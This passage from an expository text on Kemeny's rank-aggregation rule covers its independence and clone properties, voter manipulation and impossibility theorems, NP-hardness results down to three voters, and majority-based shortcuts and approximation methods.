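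Aubin and colleagues call the property that fails here independence to losers. They prove that it fails for medians under the Hamming, Cayley and Kendall tau distances and under the Minkowski distances, which include the footrule. Their main example has two abc ballots, two cab and three bca. The ranking bca is the only median under the footrule, Hamming and Kendall tau distances, so b wins. If c withdraws, a beats b by 4 to 3. Under Cayley's distance, all three candidates tie for first place, but a wins alone if c withdraws. The 3-wise Kemeny rule fails as well. Gilbert and colleagues note that its order of two candidates can depend on who else is present.

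### Blocks of neighbouring candidates

Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition, which Young used in his 1988 characterisation and called local independence of irrelevant alternatives. If all candidates are removed except some that are consecutive in a Kemeny ranking, their original order is still a Kemeny ranking.

To prove this, suppose some other order of the block had a lower total Kendall distance to the ballots. Using that order within the full ranking would not change the order of any pair that includes a candidate outside the block, because no such candidate is ranked between members of the block. The full ranking's total distance would therefore fall, so the original ranking could not have been a Kemeny ranking.

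In Example 3, abc keeps a above b if c withdraws and b above c if a withdraws. Only b's withdrawal changes the order of the other two, because a and c were not neighbours. The condition is useful for the hiring committee. If its first choice declines, it can strike out the name, and the remaining list is still a Kemeny ranking of the other applicants. The same holds if the applicant in last place withdraws.

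None of the other rules has this property. In Example 1 (two ballots abc, three bac, two cab), the footrule, Hamming and Cayley medians are all bac. If last-placed c withdraws, the result becomes ab, since a beats b by 4 to 3. In Example 2 (three ballots abc, two bca), Borda's rule and the mean ranking both return bac, and removing last-placed c again reverses the order of a and b. These reversals happen without any cycle in the majorities, so avoiding them is a considerable advantage for Kemeny's rule.

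### Adding near-identical candidates

Suppose four near-identical candidates, c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, replace c in Example 3, and every voter ranks them in that order in c's place. Independence of clones requires that the replacement not affect whether a or b wins.

Kemeny's rule violates it. Each of the four copies beats a by 5 to 4, so a ranking with a at the top overturns four majorities with a margin of 1 each, which adds 4 to its total. Overturning the single 6-to-3 majority for a over b instead adds only 3. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore b, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, a. Candidate a has fallen from first to last and b has won, although no voter has changed her mind about a and b. The same thing happened in the earlier case where eight majorities of 6 to 4 outweighed one of 8 to 2.

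Ranked pairs would still elect a, because its result depends only on the size of each majority, not on how many similar ones there are. Borda's rule does worse than Kemeny's. In Example 3 it gives a and b 10 points each and c 7, so c comes last. With four copies of c, c₁ wins with 34 points, ahead of b with 31 and a with 22. A party could therefore win under Borda's rule by nominating more candidates. Under Kemeny's rule, the copies help b in this example, so b's supporters would have a reason to nominate them.

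### When the list is fixed

A supporter of Kemeny's rule can reply that these changes to the candidates matter less when the list is fixed and the group wants to rank every candidate. An Olympic final, for example, can't include four copies of the same skater. If a list does contain six separate items, a ranking has to place a relative to each of the four copies of c. A majority prefers each copy to a, so it makes sense that the case for placing a last is stronger with four copies than with one.

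The reply is strongest when the ballots are estimates of a true order, because information about b then helps in comparing a and c. Suppose the voters in Example 3 are judges who follow Condorcet's error model and are right about each pair with probability 0.6. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a is truly better than c, given all nine ballots, is 67%. If the judges had compared only a and c, and had favoured c by 5 to 4, it would be 40%. The difference comes from the strong evidence in the ballots that a is better than b and b is better than c. A rule that satisfied Arrow's condition could not use this evidence to rank a and c. If b withdraws, a group of judges should therefore remove b from the ranking and keep a above c, without recounting the ballots.

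When ballots express preferences, the case for keeping a above c is weaker. If b is removed, five of the nine voters prefer c to a, and their opinion of b gives them no reason to accept a.

Fixing the list also does not remove duplicates already on it. Four copies of one page in a set of search results can determine which of two other pages comes first, just as the four copies of c did. Merging the copies before counting prevents this. That is easy for identical pages, but for hotels or job applicants, someone has to decide how similar two of them must be to count as copies.

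## Whether voters gain by misreporting their rankings

Under Borda's rule, a voter can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Suppose one voter's true ranking is abcd and two others submit bacd. If she reports truthfully, b gets 8 points, a 7, c 3 and d 0, so the outcome is bacd. If she reports acdb instead, b drops to 6 points and the outcome becomes abcd, her true ranking. Kemeny's rule returns bacd here whatever she submits, because the other two ballots are identical and form a majority.

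This voter clearly gained, since the outcome matches her ranking. Most cases are harder to judge, because a ranking rule returns a whole order and we can't tell from a ballot which other orders the voter prefers. For example, a voter who ranks abcd might prefer acdb, which keeps her favourite first but puts b last, or bcda, which puts her favourite last but keeps b, c and d in order. We can define strategyproofness only after deciding how voters compare such rankings. The definition also requires a rule to return a single ranking, so each rule below breaks ties by a fixed order.

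### Two definitions of a gain

Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, count a misreport as a gain only if the new outcome lies between the truthful outcome and the voter's own ranking, meaning that it agrees with her on every pair where the truthful outcome did and on at least one more. For the abcd voter, neither acdb nor bcda counts as a gain over the other, because each agrees with her on a pair that the other reverses.

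Under the second definition, a voter gains from any outcome closer to her true ranking in Kendall tau distance. The abcd voter then prefers acdb, which disagrees with her on two pairs, to bcda, which disagrees on three. Every gain under the first definition is also a gain under the second, so the second makes strategyproofness harder to achieve.

Athanasoglou (2014), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, argues that the first definition, betweenness, misses too many gains from misreporting. In his example, seven voters rank six candidates, and one voter's true ranking is bfdeca. If she reports it, Kemeny's rule returns cfbdae, which puts her fifth choice first and disagrees with her on six pairs. If she reports afbedc, the outcome is fbdaec, which disagrees with her on only three. Under betweenness this is not a gain, because the new outcome reverses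 her order of c and a, her two least favourite candidates, which the old outcome preserved.

The second definition also has a weakness, because it treats all pairs alike. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe a professor who ranks three job applicants abc. The rankings bac and acb are each one swap away from his, so the definition counts him as indifferent between them. But if the department will hire the highest-ranked applicant who is still available, he has reason to prefer acb. It gives him a better hire than bac when all three are available or only a and b are, and a worse one only when just b and c are.

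Giving voters more freedom in how they compare outcomes makes strategyproofness harder to achieve. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite a theorem that if voters' preferences over rankings can be any that respect betweenness, every neutral and strategyproof rule is a dictatorship.

### What Kemeny's rule can prevent

Bossert and Sprumont proved that no voter can gain in the betweenness sense under Kemeny's rule, for any number of candidates. Let s be a voter's true ranking, r the truthful outcome, and r′ a ranking between them. If she reports s′ instead, the lead of r over r′ in total distance changes by

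[d(s, r) − d(s, r′)] − [d(s′, r) − d(s′, r′)].

The first bracket equals d(r, r′) because r′ lies between s and r. The second is at most d(r, r′) by the triangle inequality. So r's lead over r′ cannot shrink. Since r was already ahead of r′, or tied with it and favoured by the tie-breaking order, the misreport cannot make r′ the outcome.

The footrule has a similar protection if "between" has its positional meaning, because the proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that distances add when one ranking lies between two others. Borda's rule has neither protection, as the opening example shows, and under the mean ranking a voter can gain by misreporting even with three candidates. Suppose four voters submit abc and two submit bca. The mean ranking is bac, with a sum of squared distances of 6, against 8 for abc. If one abc voter instead reports cab, the reverse of bac, the sums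 become 14 and 12, and the outcome is abc. Because the distances are squared, she can exaggerate her opposition to bac and obtain her true ranking.

With three candidates, Kemeny's rule also comes close to meeting the stricter definition. Betweenness leaves out only one kind of gain, in which misreporting replaces an outcome two swaps from the voter's true ranking with the reverse of that outcome, which is one swap away. Athanasoglou shows that a single ballot can have this effect only if every pair of candidates is tied before or after the ballot changes, which cannot happen with an odd number of voters.

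With an even number of voters, the result depends on how the group breaks ties. Suppose the tie-breaking order starts with abc and lists cba ahead of both acb and cab. If two voters report their true rankings, bca and acb, all six rankings tie and the outcome is abc, which is two swaps from bca. If the bca voter instead reports cba, the medians are acb, cab and cba, and cba wins the tie-break. That outcome is only one swap from her true ranking. Athanasoglou and colleagues characterise the tie-breaking orders that prevent this, and alphabetical order is one of them.

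Two voters can still gain by misreporting together. Suppose five voters submit abc, abc, bca, cab and cba. The medians abc, bca and cab are then tied, and the tie-breaking order selects bca. If the cab voter and one abc voter both report acb instead, acb becomes the only median. The outcome then differs from each of their true rankings on one pair instead of two.

### A manipulation with four candidates

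With four candidates, no tie-breaking order makes Kemeny's rule strategyproof in the stricter sense. Athanasoglou's proof uses five voters with the rankings dcba, dacb, bdac, cbda and abcd. Candidate d beats a by 4 to 1, and 3-to-2 majorities prefer b to a, a to c, c to b, b to d and d to c. Every cycle among these majorities includes the majority preference for c over b, so Kemeny's rule reverses only that preference and returns bdac.

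If the dcba voter reports cdba, c beats d by 3 to 2 and the other majorities stay the same. Every cycle now includes the majority for a over c, so the outcome becomes cbda.

| Pair in the voter's true order | Truthful outcome bdac | New outcome cbda |
|---|---|---|
| d above c | agrees | disagrees |
| d above b | disagrees | disagrees |
| d above a | agrees | agrees |
| c above b | disagrees | agrees |
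| c above a | disagrees | agrees |
| b above a | agrees | agrees |

When the voter misreports, the consensus ranking stops matching her true preferences on one pair but starts matching them on two others. Her favourite, d, drops from second to third, but her second choice, c, rises from last to first. Each outcome is the only median of its profile, so no tie-breaking order can prevent the gain.

### The impossibility theorem

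*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* shows that the problem extends far beyond Kemeny's rule. No anonymous rule that respects every unanimous pair is strategyproof in the stricter sense if there are

- four candidates and the number of voters is a multiple of four, or
- five or more candidates and the number of voters is even.

The theorem does not assume neutrality, which conflicts with anonymity for every even number of voters when a rule returns a single ranking.

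A SAT solver proved the two smallest cases, five candidates with two voters and four candidates with four voters. In the first case, there are 14,400 possible profiles, or pairs of rankings the voters can report, and a rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each. The formula has a variable for each permissible outcome of each profile. Its clauses require exactly one outcome per profile and forbid any two outcomes that would let a voter gain by changing the reported ranking. The formula has 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that no assignment satisfies all of them.

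Two arguments extend these cases to larger ones. First, suppose a suitable rule existed for six candidates. We could take any five-candidate profile and add a sixth candidate at the bottom of every ballot. The rule would have to rank that candidate last, so its order of the other five would give a suitable rule for five candidates, but no such rule exists.

Second, suppose a suitable rule existed for four voters and five candidates. We could apply it to two voters by counting each ballot twice. If a voter changed her ballot, we could change her two copies one at a time. Neither change could bring the outcome closer to her true ranking, so the two changes together could not either. This would give a suitable rule for two voters, which is again impossible.

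The shortest readable proof of the case with five candidates and two voters is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Manuel Eberl therefore verified the whole theorem, including both base cases, in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof from the axioms.

The theorem does not cover every case, and suitable rules exist for four candidates with two, three or five voters. Athanasoglou and colleagues found the two-voter rule by computer. It places one designated candidate as low as unanimity allows, so it does not treat candidates equally. For five or more candidates and an odd number of voters, at least three, no suitable rule exists if the rule must place x above y whenever all voters but one prefer x. If one did, fixing one voter's ballot would produce a suitable rule for the remaining even number of voters, which the theorem rules out. Kemeny's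 rule meets the all-but-one requirement whenever there are more voters than candidates, by the 1 − 1/m threshold derived earlier.

Dropping any one of the conditions makes strategyproofness possible, but the resulting rules have little appeal. A rule that always returns the same ranking ignores unanimous preferences, and a dictatorship violates anonymity. Athanasoglou and colleagues found "semi-dictator" rules, which copy one voter's ranking but let the others decide the order of certain neighbouring pairs. With ten candidates, the others can decide at most three of the 45 pairs. Adopting one ballot drawn at random is strategyproof and treats voters equally, but it leaves the result to chance.

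### The majority principle also conflicts with strategyproofness

The main theorem does not cover odd numbers of voters. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* has a second theorem that does, proved by hand, which shows that no rule following the majority principle is strategyproof with four or more candidates and nine or more voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters. For exactly four candidates, a computer proof covers every electorate of three or more voters.

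The hand proof starts with nine ballots: cdba, badc, dbac, cbad, adcb, cadb, dcba, dabc and abcd. The majorities agree with the ranking adcb on every pair except one, since five voters prefer b to a. If any of the first four voters swapped a and b, the majorities would agree with adcb on every pair, and the rule would have to return it. For the original ballots, a strategyproof rule must therefore return a ranking at least as close to each of these four voters' rankings as adcb is. The adcb voter could obtain dbac, three swaps from her own ranking, by reporting dabc, so the outcome must also be within three swaps of adcb. Only adcb meets all five conditions.

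Suppose the dbac voter reports dbca. The majorities then agree with dcba on every pair except a and d, and five similar limits force the outcome dcba. Her true ranking, dbac, disagrees with dcba on two pairs and with adcb on three, so she gains by misreporting.

We can add candidates by placing them in the same order at the bottom of every ballot. We can add voters in pairs with opposite rankings, which leave the margins unchanged. For even electorates, we start from two copies of the nine ballots.

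### How much a voter can gain

If every acceptable rule can be manipulated, the rules can still be compared by how much a voter can gain. The incentive ratio measures this gain by the number of candidate pairs on which the outcome agrees with the voter's true ranking. It is the largest factor by which a misreport can multiply that number, compared with an honest vote, over all profiles with any number of voters. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof. The table gives the ratios for m candidates, with m at least 4 and M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

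| Rule | Incentive ratio | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | between M − m and M | 35 to 45 |
| Mean ranking | M | 45 |
| Borda's rule, plurality and other positional scoring rules | unbounded | unbounded |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 8 |

The figure for the mean ranking also applies to every other rule, except Kemeny's, that minimises a sum of convex, increasing functions of the Kendall tau distance.

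The ratio is unbounded when a voter can gain by misreporting even though the truthful outcome agrees with her on no pair. Suppose two voters submit opposite rankings of ten candidates. Borda's rule ties all ten, and suppose the tie-breaking order then returns the second voter's ranking. If the first voter moves her favourite down to sixth place, her next five candidates each gain a point and finish above her last four, so the outcome agrees with her true ranking on 20 pairs.

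A voter whose ballot is the exact reverse of the consensus ranking cannot gain by misreporting under Kemeny's rule. Every ranking lies between a ballot and its reverse, so any improvement for her would be a gain in the betweenness sense, which the rule prevents. She cannot gain under the mean ranking either.

The footrule does not share this protection. Suppose three voters' true rankings are abcd, dcba and cdba. The last two tie, each at a total footrule distance of 10, and the tie-breaking order selects dcba, which reverses the first voter's ranking. If she reports cdba instead, that ranking wins, and it agrees with her on the order of c and d. If the tie-breaking order selects cdba, a first voter whose true ranking is abdc gains in the same way by reporting dcba. The footrule's ratio is therefore unbounded too, although the voter gains only one pair.

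For Kemeny's rule, the worst known case needs a profile with exactly two medians that disagree on M − m + 1 pairs. Suppose the tie-breaking order selects one of them, and a voter's true ranking is the reverse of that median except for one swap of neighbours, so she agrees with the outcome on one pair. If she reports the exact reverse, she makes the other median win, which agrees with her on M − m pairs. With ten candidates, her agreement with the outcome rises from 1 pair to 35. In the four-candidate example above, which involved no tie, the voter's agreement rose only from 3 pairs to 4.

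The ratio can therefore be misleading. Plurality has an unbounded ratio, yet a voter can gain at most m − 2 pairs by misreporting, which is 8 with ten candidates. Kemeny's rule has a finite ratio but allows a gain of 34. The ratio also doesn't measure how often a voter could gain, or how much she would need to know about the other ballots. A voter in a large election will rarely know that two particular rankings are tied.

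### Limiting the gain

The Minimal Compromise rule orders candidates by their worst position on any ballot. Among rules that respect unanimous pairs and score each candidate only by how often it appears in each position, none has a lower ratio. Voters can still manipulate it. If two voters submit abcd and bacd, a and b tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking gives abcd. If the second voter instead reports bcad, the outcome is bacd, her true ranking.

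The rule has a low ratio, but it can let one voter override a large majority. If 99 voters submit abcd and one submits dcba, the worst positions of b and c are third and those of a and d are fourth, so the outcome is bcad. The one dissenting voter has moved everyone else's favourite from first place to third. A group that values majorities would be unlikely to accept this to reduce an incentive to lie.

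Proportional rules give better protection against misreporting when few voters rank many candidates. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule guarantees that each of n voters agrees with the outcome on at least M/n of the M candidate pairs, rounded down. If a voter already agrees on that many pairs, misreporting can multiply her agreement by at most about n. For a committee of five that ranks ten candidates, the guarantee is 9 of the 45 pairs, so the limit is 5. The limit grows with the number of voters, so it gives little protection in a large election.

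The impossibility applies to all three views of consensus, but they differ in what a voter can gain by misreporting. Kemeny's rule has the clearest advantage over Borda's rule and the mean ranking, because a voter who misreports can never improve the outcome on some pairs without losing on others. This matters most when voters care strongly about particular pairs, since a misreport could lose them one of those pairs. If they care only about how many pairs the outcome ranks as they do, a small committee has more reason to choose a proportional rule.

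## Computing the ranking: difficulty, majority shortcuts and substitutes

A rule's properties help a group only if the group can compute the outcome. Otherwise, the group will use a faster method, which may lack those properties.

Borda's rule and the footrule are easy to compute because Borda's rule only adds up points and the footrule reduces to an assignment problem. Kemeny's rule is harder. With ten candidates, a computer can try all 3.6 million rankings. With 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but a program can avoid listing them by finding the best order of each small set of candidates and building up to larger sets. This works because placing x directly below a set adds the same amount to the total distance whatever the set's order. Twenty candidates have only about a million subsets, but each further candidate doubles that number, so the method is infeasible for a hundred web pages.

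### Breaking cycles in a network

Finding a Kemeny median means reversing the set of arrows with the smallest total weight that leaves no cycle in the network of majority margins. With three candidates, reversing the lightest arrow in any cycle is enough. With many candidates, thousands of cycles can share arrows, and reversing the lightest arrow in one may not break the others.

Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why the equivalence also works in the other direction. If every arrow in a network is given a weight of 2, combining the pairs of ballots that Young and Levenglick used gives a profile with exactly these margins. A fast method for finding Kemeny rankings would therefore also solve the feedback arc set problem quickly for any network.

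Breaking cycles is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick concluded in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard to compute.

### From many voters to three

The 1989 argument may need a great many voters. A web search tool that merges results from other search engines has thousands of pages to rank but only a few engines acting as voters. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), proved that computing a Kemeny ranking is already NP-hard with four ballots. If we replace every arrow from x to y with two arrows, one from x to a new candidate and one from there to y, the smallest number of arrows to reverse stays the same. Four voters can produce any network modified in this way.

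That argument depends on many tied pairs, and no pair can tie when the number of voters is odd. Every two candidates then have an arrow between them, and for 14 years nobody knew whether breaking cycles in such complete networks was hard. Noga Alon and Vincent Conitzer each proved in 2006 that it is. In 2019, Georg Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce a variant of Conitzer's networks, so the problem is hard for seven voters. It is also hard for every larger odd number, because adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin.

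Only the cases of three and five voters remained open. (With two voters the problem is easy, because either ballot is a median.) Peters settled both cases in July 2026 by proving that three voters are enough to make the problem hard. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the argument, which Peters then simplified and formalised in the proof-checking language Lean with the help of other AI models. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result.

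### How three ballots can hide a hard problem

Both proofs start from maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Peters turns each network into three ballots whose Kemeny median gives the answer.

The building block has six candidates, A to F, and three ballots: AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. The ballots split 2 to 1 on every pair. Each candidate beats all those later in the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Every ranking overturns at least three of these majorities, and exactly two rankings overturn only three. One, ABCDEF, overturns the three exceptions. The other, DAEBFC, respects the exceptions but overturns the majorities for B over D, C over D and C over E.

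Peters makes one copy of this block for each point of the network. A point belongs to the left side if the median orders its copy as ABCDEF, and to the right if the order is DAEBFC. The copies have a fixed order, and every candidate in an earlier copy beats every candidate in a later one. Peters also replaces each letter with M candidates who always stay together, where M is so large that any further mistake within or between copies would add more to the total than all the other choices could save.

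Each link then gets two extra candidates. The first has a good position available if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the second if at least one end is on the right. If the link runs between the sides, both candidates can take good positions. If both ends are on the same side, one candidate has to take a worse position, which adds M to the total. The lowest total is therefore a constant minus M times the largest possible number of links between the sides, apart from an error smaller than M.

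The result is about the worst case, and the proof uses very artificial ballots. It rules out a fast method that works for every profile, unless all the other problems in the class also have fast methods. The rankings from a typical committee or set of search results may still be easy to combine.

Computing the mean ranking is also NP-hard. Lederer and colleagues proved this for four voters, and Peters notes that their proof can now start from three.

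### Finding the winner and checking the result

Finding only a winner is also hard. Madarasi proved that, with three voters, deciding whether a candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. This class, which computer scientists believe is larger than NP, contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could send one batch of questions to a machine that answers NP problems. Showing that x can win is harder than showing that some ranking has a low total, because it requires finding a ranking with x first and proving that no other ranking has a lower total. Deciding whether x ranks above y in some median, or in every median, is equally hard.

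Checking whether an announced ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. A critic can refute a false claim by producing a better ranking, but true claims probably don't all have short proofs. A losing candidate in a large contest may therefore have no practical way to verify the outcome, which is a disadvantage for a voting rule.

Sometimes a short proof of optimality does exist. Akbari and Escobedo describe a lower bound based on cycles that have no pair in common. Any ranking must overturn at least one majority in each cycle, so its total is at least the sum of the minorities plus the smallest margin from each cycle. In the six-candidate block, the cycles D→A→B→D, E→B→C→E and F→C→D→F share no pair. Every ranking therefore has a total of at least 15 + 3 = 18, which ABCDEF reaches. If a group publishes such cycles with its ranking, anyone can check the result by hand.

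Finding a median ranking becomes hard as soon as majorities can form a cycle. If every pairwise majority includes more than two-thirds of the voters, there can be no cycle, because each voter agrees with at most two of the three steps of a cycle x over y, y over z, z over x. The majorities then form a ranking, which is the only median. Madarasi proved that the problem is NP-complete under any weaker guarantee. With nine voters, for example, the problem is easy if every majority has at least seven votes, but hard in general if majorities are only guaranteed to have six.

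### Splitting the candidates into groups

Majority properties make the search much shorter. By Truchon's result, a computer can rank each group separately and then join the rankings in the order that the extended Condorcet criterion gives the groups. For the women's short programme at the 2002 Olympics, that means comparing 720 orders and 6 orders, instead of about 10²⁸ rankings of all 27 skaters.

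Finding the groups is fast. Akbari and Escobedo's method sorts the candidates by their number of pairwise victories and puts those with equal numbers together. It then merges neighbouring groups until every candidate beats every candidate in the groups below. Phung and Hamel extend this method to account for pairs whose order is already known.

Nadja Betzler, Robert Bredereck and Rolf Niedermeier found another shortcut, the three-quarters rule. It applies to a candidate x if, for every other candidate y, at least three-quarters of the voters agree on which of the two is better. Every Kemeny ranking then orders x and each y as that majority does.

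To prove this, suppose that at least three-quarters of voters prefer x to y, but a Kemeny ranking has y above x. Among the candidates between them, let L be those that at least three-quarters of voters rank above x, and R those that at least three-quarters rank below x. Reordering this stretch as L, x, y, R, with the original order kept within L and within R, moves x above y and above every member of R, as at least three-quarters of voters prefer in each case. The only other change is that members of L may move above y or above members of R. At least half of the voters agree with each of these moves, because at least three-quarters prefer the member of L to x, at least three-quarters prefer x to the other candidate, and these two groups share at least half of the voters. The total distance therefore falls, so the original ranking wasn't a median. The case in which y beats x is similar.

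The rule requires a three-quarters majority in every comparison involving x. It therefore does not apply to a in the earlier ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, where a beats b on three of the four but ties with c.

Splitting by the extended Condorcet criterion does at least as well as the three-quarters rule when the shares exceed three-quarters, because every candidate above x then beats every candidate below x. Akbari and Escobedo say this always holds, but it can fail at exactly three-quarters. Suppose four voters submit abc, abc, bca and cab. Three of them prefer a to b and three prefer b to c, so the three-quarters rule applies to b and gives abc, which is the only median. But a and c are tied, so the extended criterion cannot split the candidates.

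*Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* lowers the threshold when there are few candidates. A share s below three-quarters is enough for m candidates if

m < (6 − 5s) / (4(3 − 4s)).

For example, 74% is enough for up to 14 candidates. The formula can't be improved much, since the share must approach three-quarters as the number of candidates grows, but there is some room, because the known counterexample at 74% needs at least 56 candidates. The gain of a percentage point is small, but it covers cases that the extended criterion misses, because two groups of 74% may overlap in only 48% of the voters.

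### Settling one pair at a time

A different shortcut, which Phung and Hamel developed from earlier work by Robin Milosz and Hamel, can settle the order of x and y even when their other comparisons are close. Write m(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y. Then x stands above y in every Kemeny ranking if, for some α between 0 and 1,

m(x, y) > Σ max(0, α · m(y, z) + (1 − α) · m(z, x)),

where the sum runs over all candidates z that could stand between y and x.

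The proof uses the same two moves as the proof of the 1 − 1/m threshold. Moving y down overturns majorities for y over the candidates between x and y, and moving x up overturns majorities for those candidates over x. If a weighted average of the two resulting changes in the total is negative, at least one of the moves lowers the total.

In the earlier profile where eight of ten voters prefer x to y, the margin is 6. Each of the eight other candidates loses to y and beats x by a margin of 2, so each adds 2 to the sum. The sum is 16, which exceeds 6, so the test is inconclusive. This is correct because the median ranks y above x. With only two other candidates, the sum would be 4, which is less than 6, so x would have to rank above y.

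Each settled pair can help settle others. If z stands above y in every median, z can't lie below y and above x, so it drops out of the sum. In Phung and Hamel's profile of four ballots and eight candidates, the voters split 2 to 2 on candidates 1 and 2, but every median places 2 above 8 and 8 above 1, and therefore 2 above 1. The extended criterion alone separates only candidate 6 from the other seven, which leaves 5,040 orders to compare. The settled pairs divide the candidates into the groups {2, 3, 5, 8}, {1, 7}, {4} and {6}, which leaves 24 + 2 = 26.

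Phung and Hamel also tested larger profiles of 500 candidates and 10 voters, with ballots drawn from Mallows' model. The last column of the table shows results with two refinements added. One settles pairs whose order need hold only in some median, not in every median, and the other solves small subproblems exactly.

| Chance that a voter judges a pair correctly | Pairs settled | Largest group, extended criterion alone | Largest group, with settled pairs |
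|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 99.8% | 27 | 11 |
| 56% | 99.7% | 58 | 17 |
| 54% | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 53% | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 51% | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

The last row shows the limits of these shortcuts. Even with 95% of pairs settled, nearly all the candidates remain in one group, because a few open pairs can link them together.

The shortcuts also help commercial software that solves Kemeny's problem exactly. In tests with 100 candidates, where voters judged pairs correctly 53% or 54% of the time, the full method cut solving time by an average factor of 200 to 1,000, depending on the number of voters. With almost random ballots, the factor was only 1.5 to 6. Among the complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, only four profiles took more than 300 seconds to solve.

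Ali and Meila found a similar pattern when they compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. Their problems fell into three kinds, depending on whether the ballots showed strong, weak or no consensus. Kemeny's rule is therefore easiest to compute when the ballots are good evidence of a common order. The search takes longest when the ballots are nearly random, which is also when the resulting ranking is least meaningful.

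### Substitutes and what they lose

If exact computation takes too long, a group can choose a ranking whose Kendall total is at most some multiple of the minimum. This multiple is called the approximation factor.

**The footrule median** has a total Kendall tau distance from the votes of at most twice the minimum, by the Diaconis–Graham inequality. It can rank a Condorcet winner last, as in the earlier case with eleven voters.

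Another substitute is the best ballot, which is the submitted ranking with the lowest total distance to the others. Let k be a Kemeny median with total T. The distance between two ballots s and t is at most d(s, k) + d(k, t), so the totals of the n ballots add up to at most 2(n − 1)T. The lowest total is no more than their average, so it is at most (2 − 2/n)T, which is 4T/3 for three voters. However, the best ballot may not put the majority winner first. With the ballots axbc, bxca and cxab, x beats every other candidate by a majority, but no ballot puts x first.

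**Sorting around a pivot.** Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proposed picking a candidate at random, placing everyone who beats it above and everyone else below, and repeating this within each part. They proved that the expected total is at most twice the minimum. Choosing the better of this ranking and a random ballot reduces the expected factor to 11/7.

A Condorcet winner always comes first under the pivot method, because it beats every pivot. The method also satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion. If x belongs to a group that beats all outsiders and y is an outsider, the method could rank y above x only by using a pivot that loses to y but not to x. No such pivot exists, because every pivot in the group beats y and every pivot outside it loses to x.

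Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy (2007) gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for Kemeny's rule. For any ε greater than 0, it finds a ranking whose total disagreement with the voters is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The bound on its running time grows at least exponentially as ε shrinks. The guarantee applies only to the total, so it doesn't protect majorities. If a and b are the only candidates, and 501 voters prefer a while 499 prefer b, ranking b first gives a total only 0.4% above the minimum. For any fixed ε, a narrow enough majority can lose this way.

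**Copeland's rule** has an approximation factor of 4. Let J(x) be the number of candidates that x doesn't beat. If there are no cycles or ties, J(x) is x's position in the majority ranking, with positions numbered from 0. Copeland's rule sorts the candidates by J, which gives a ranking as close as possible to J in footrule distance. The ranking's footrule distance to any ballot is therefore at most twice that ballot's distance to J. This makes it at most four times the number of pairs on which the ballot disagrees with the majority. Summed over all ballots, these disagreements are at most the Kemeny minimum, because no ranking can disagree with fewer ballots on a pair than the majority does.

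Borda's rule has a proven approximation factor of 5, according to *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026). In their experiments, Copeland's rankings tended to have lower total distances to the input rankings than Borda's.

| Method | Factor | Condorcet winner always first? | Unanimous preferences always kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
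| Footrule median | 2 | No | Only with Kendall tie-breaking |
| Best ballot | 2 − 2/n | No | Yes |
| Pivot sorting | 2 on average | Yes | Yes |
| Approximation scheme | 1 + ε | No | No |
| Copeland | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | 5 | No | Yes |

The approximation factor is therefore a poor guide to which properties a method satisfies. Copeland's rule has one of the weakest guarantees on total distance, yet it always elects a Condorcet winner. The approximation scheme can fail to elect one even when its total is very close to the minimum.

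Another option is to solve only small groups exactly. Akbari and Escobedo's method divides larger groups further by number of pairwise victories, although nothing guarantees that the new parts are in the right order. Phung and Hamel tested a version that also uses settled pairs and solves groups of up to 16 candidates exactly. They used 100 profiles of 50 candidates, with voters who were right about 53% of the time. The method found a median in every profile with 20 voters but in only 26 with five voters, where the average total was still only about 1.5% above the minimum.

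### When some pairs are fixed in advance

Sometimes experts already know the correct order of some pairs. In Phung and Hamel's example, a laboratory has merged old, noisy measurements into a ranking and later learns that certain biological steps must occur in a fixed order. The task is then to find the best ranking that respects the fixed pairs.

Their simplest method modifies Copeland's rule by counting each fixed pair as a victory for the candidate who must come first. It keeps the factor of 4, measured against the best ranking that respects the fixed pairs. It also puts a Condorcet winner first if some Kemeny median satisfies all the fixed pairs. But its output can violate the fixed pairs. For example, if every voter submits acdb and the experts require b above a, then a and c have two victories each and b and d have one, so a ranks above b.

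A slower method avoids this. It solves a relaxed version of the problem in which "x above y" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, and ranks the candidates by the sum of their values. Fixed pairs have the value 1, and because the values must be consistent across every three candidates, the final ranking always respects those pairs. The factor is again 4. Alone, the method doesn't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner, but it does if the group first splits the candidates by majorities and applies the method within each part.

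### Repairing a ranking neighbour by neighbour

A group that has already computed a substitute ranking can recover many of the lost majority properties at little cost. Dwork and colleagues call the procedure local Kemenization:

1. Take the candidates in the order of the substitute ranking and start a new list with the first.
2. Add the next candidate at the bottom of the new list.
3. While a majority prefers this candidate to the one directly above it, exchange the two.
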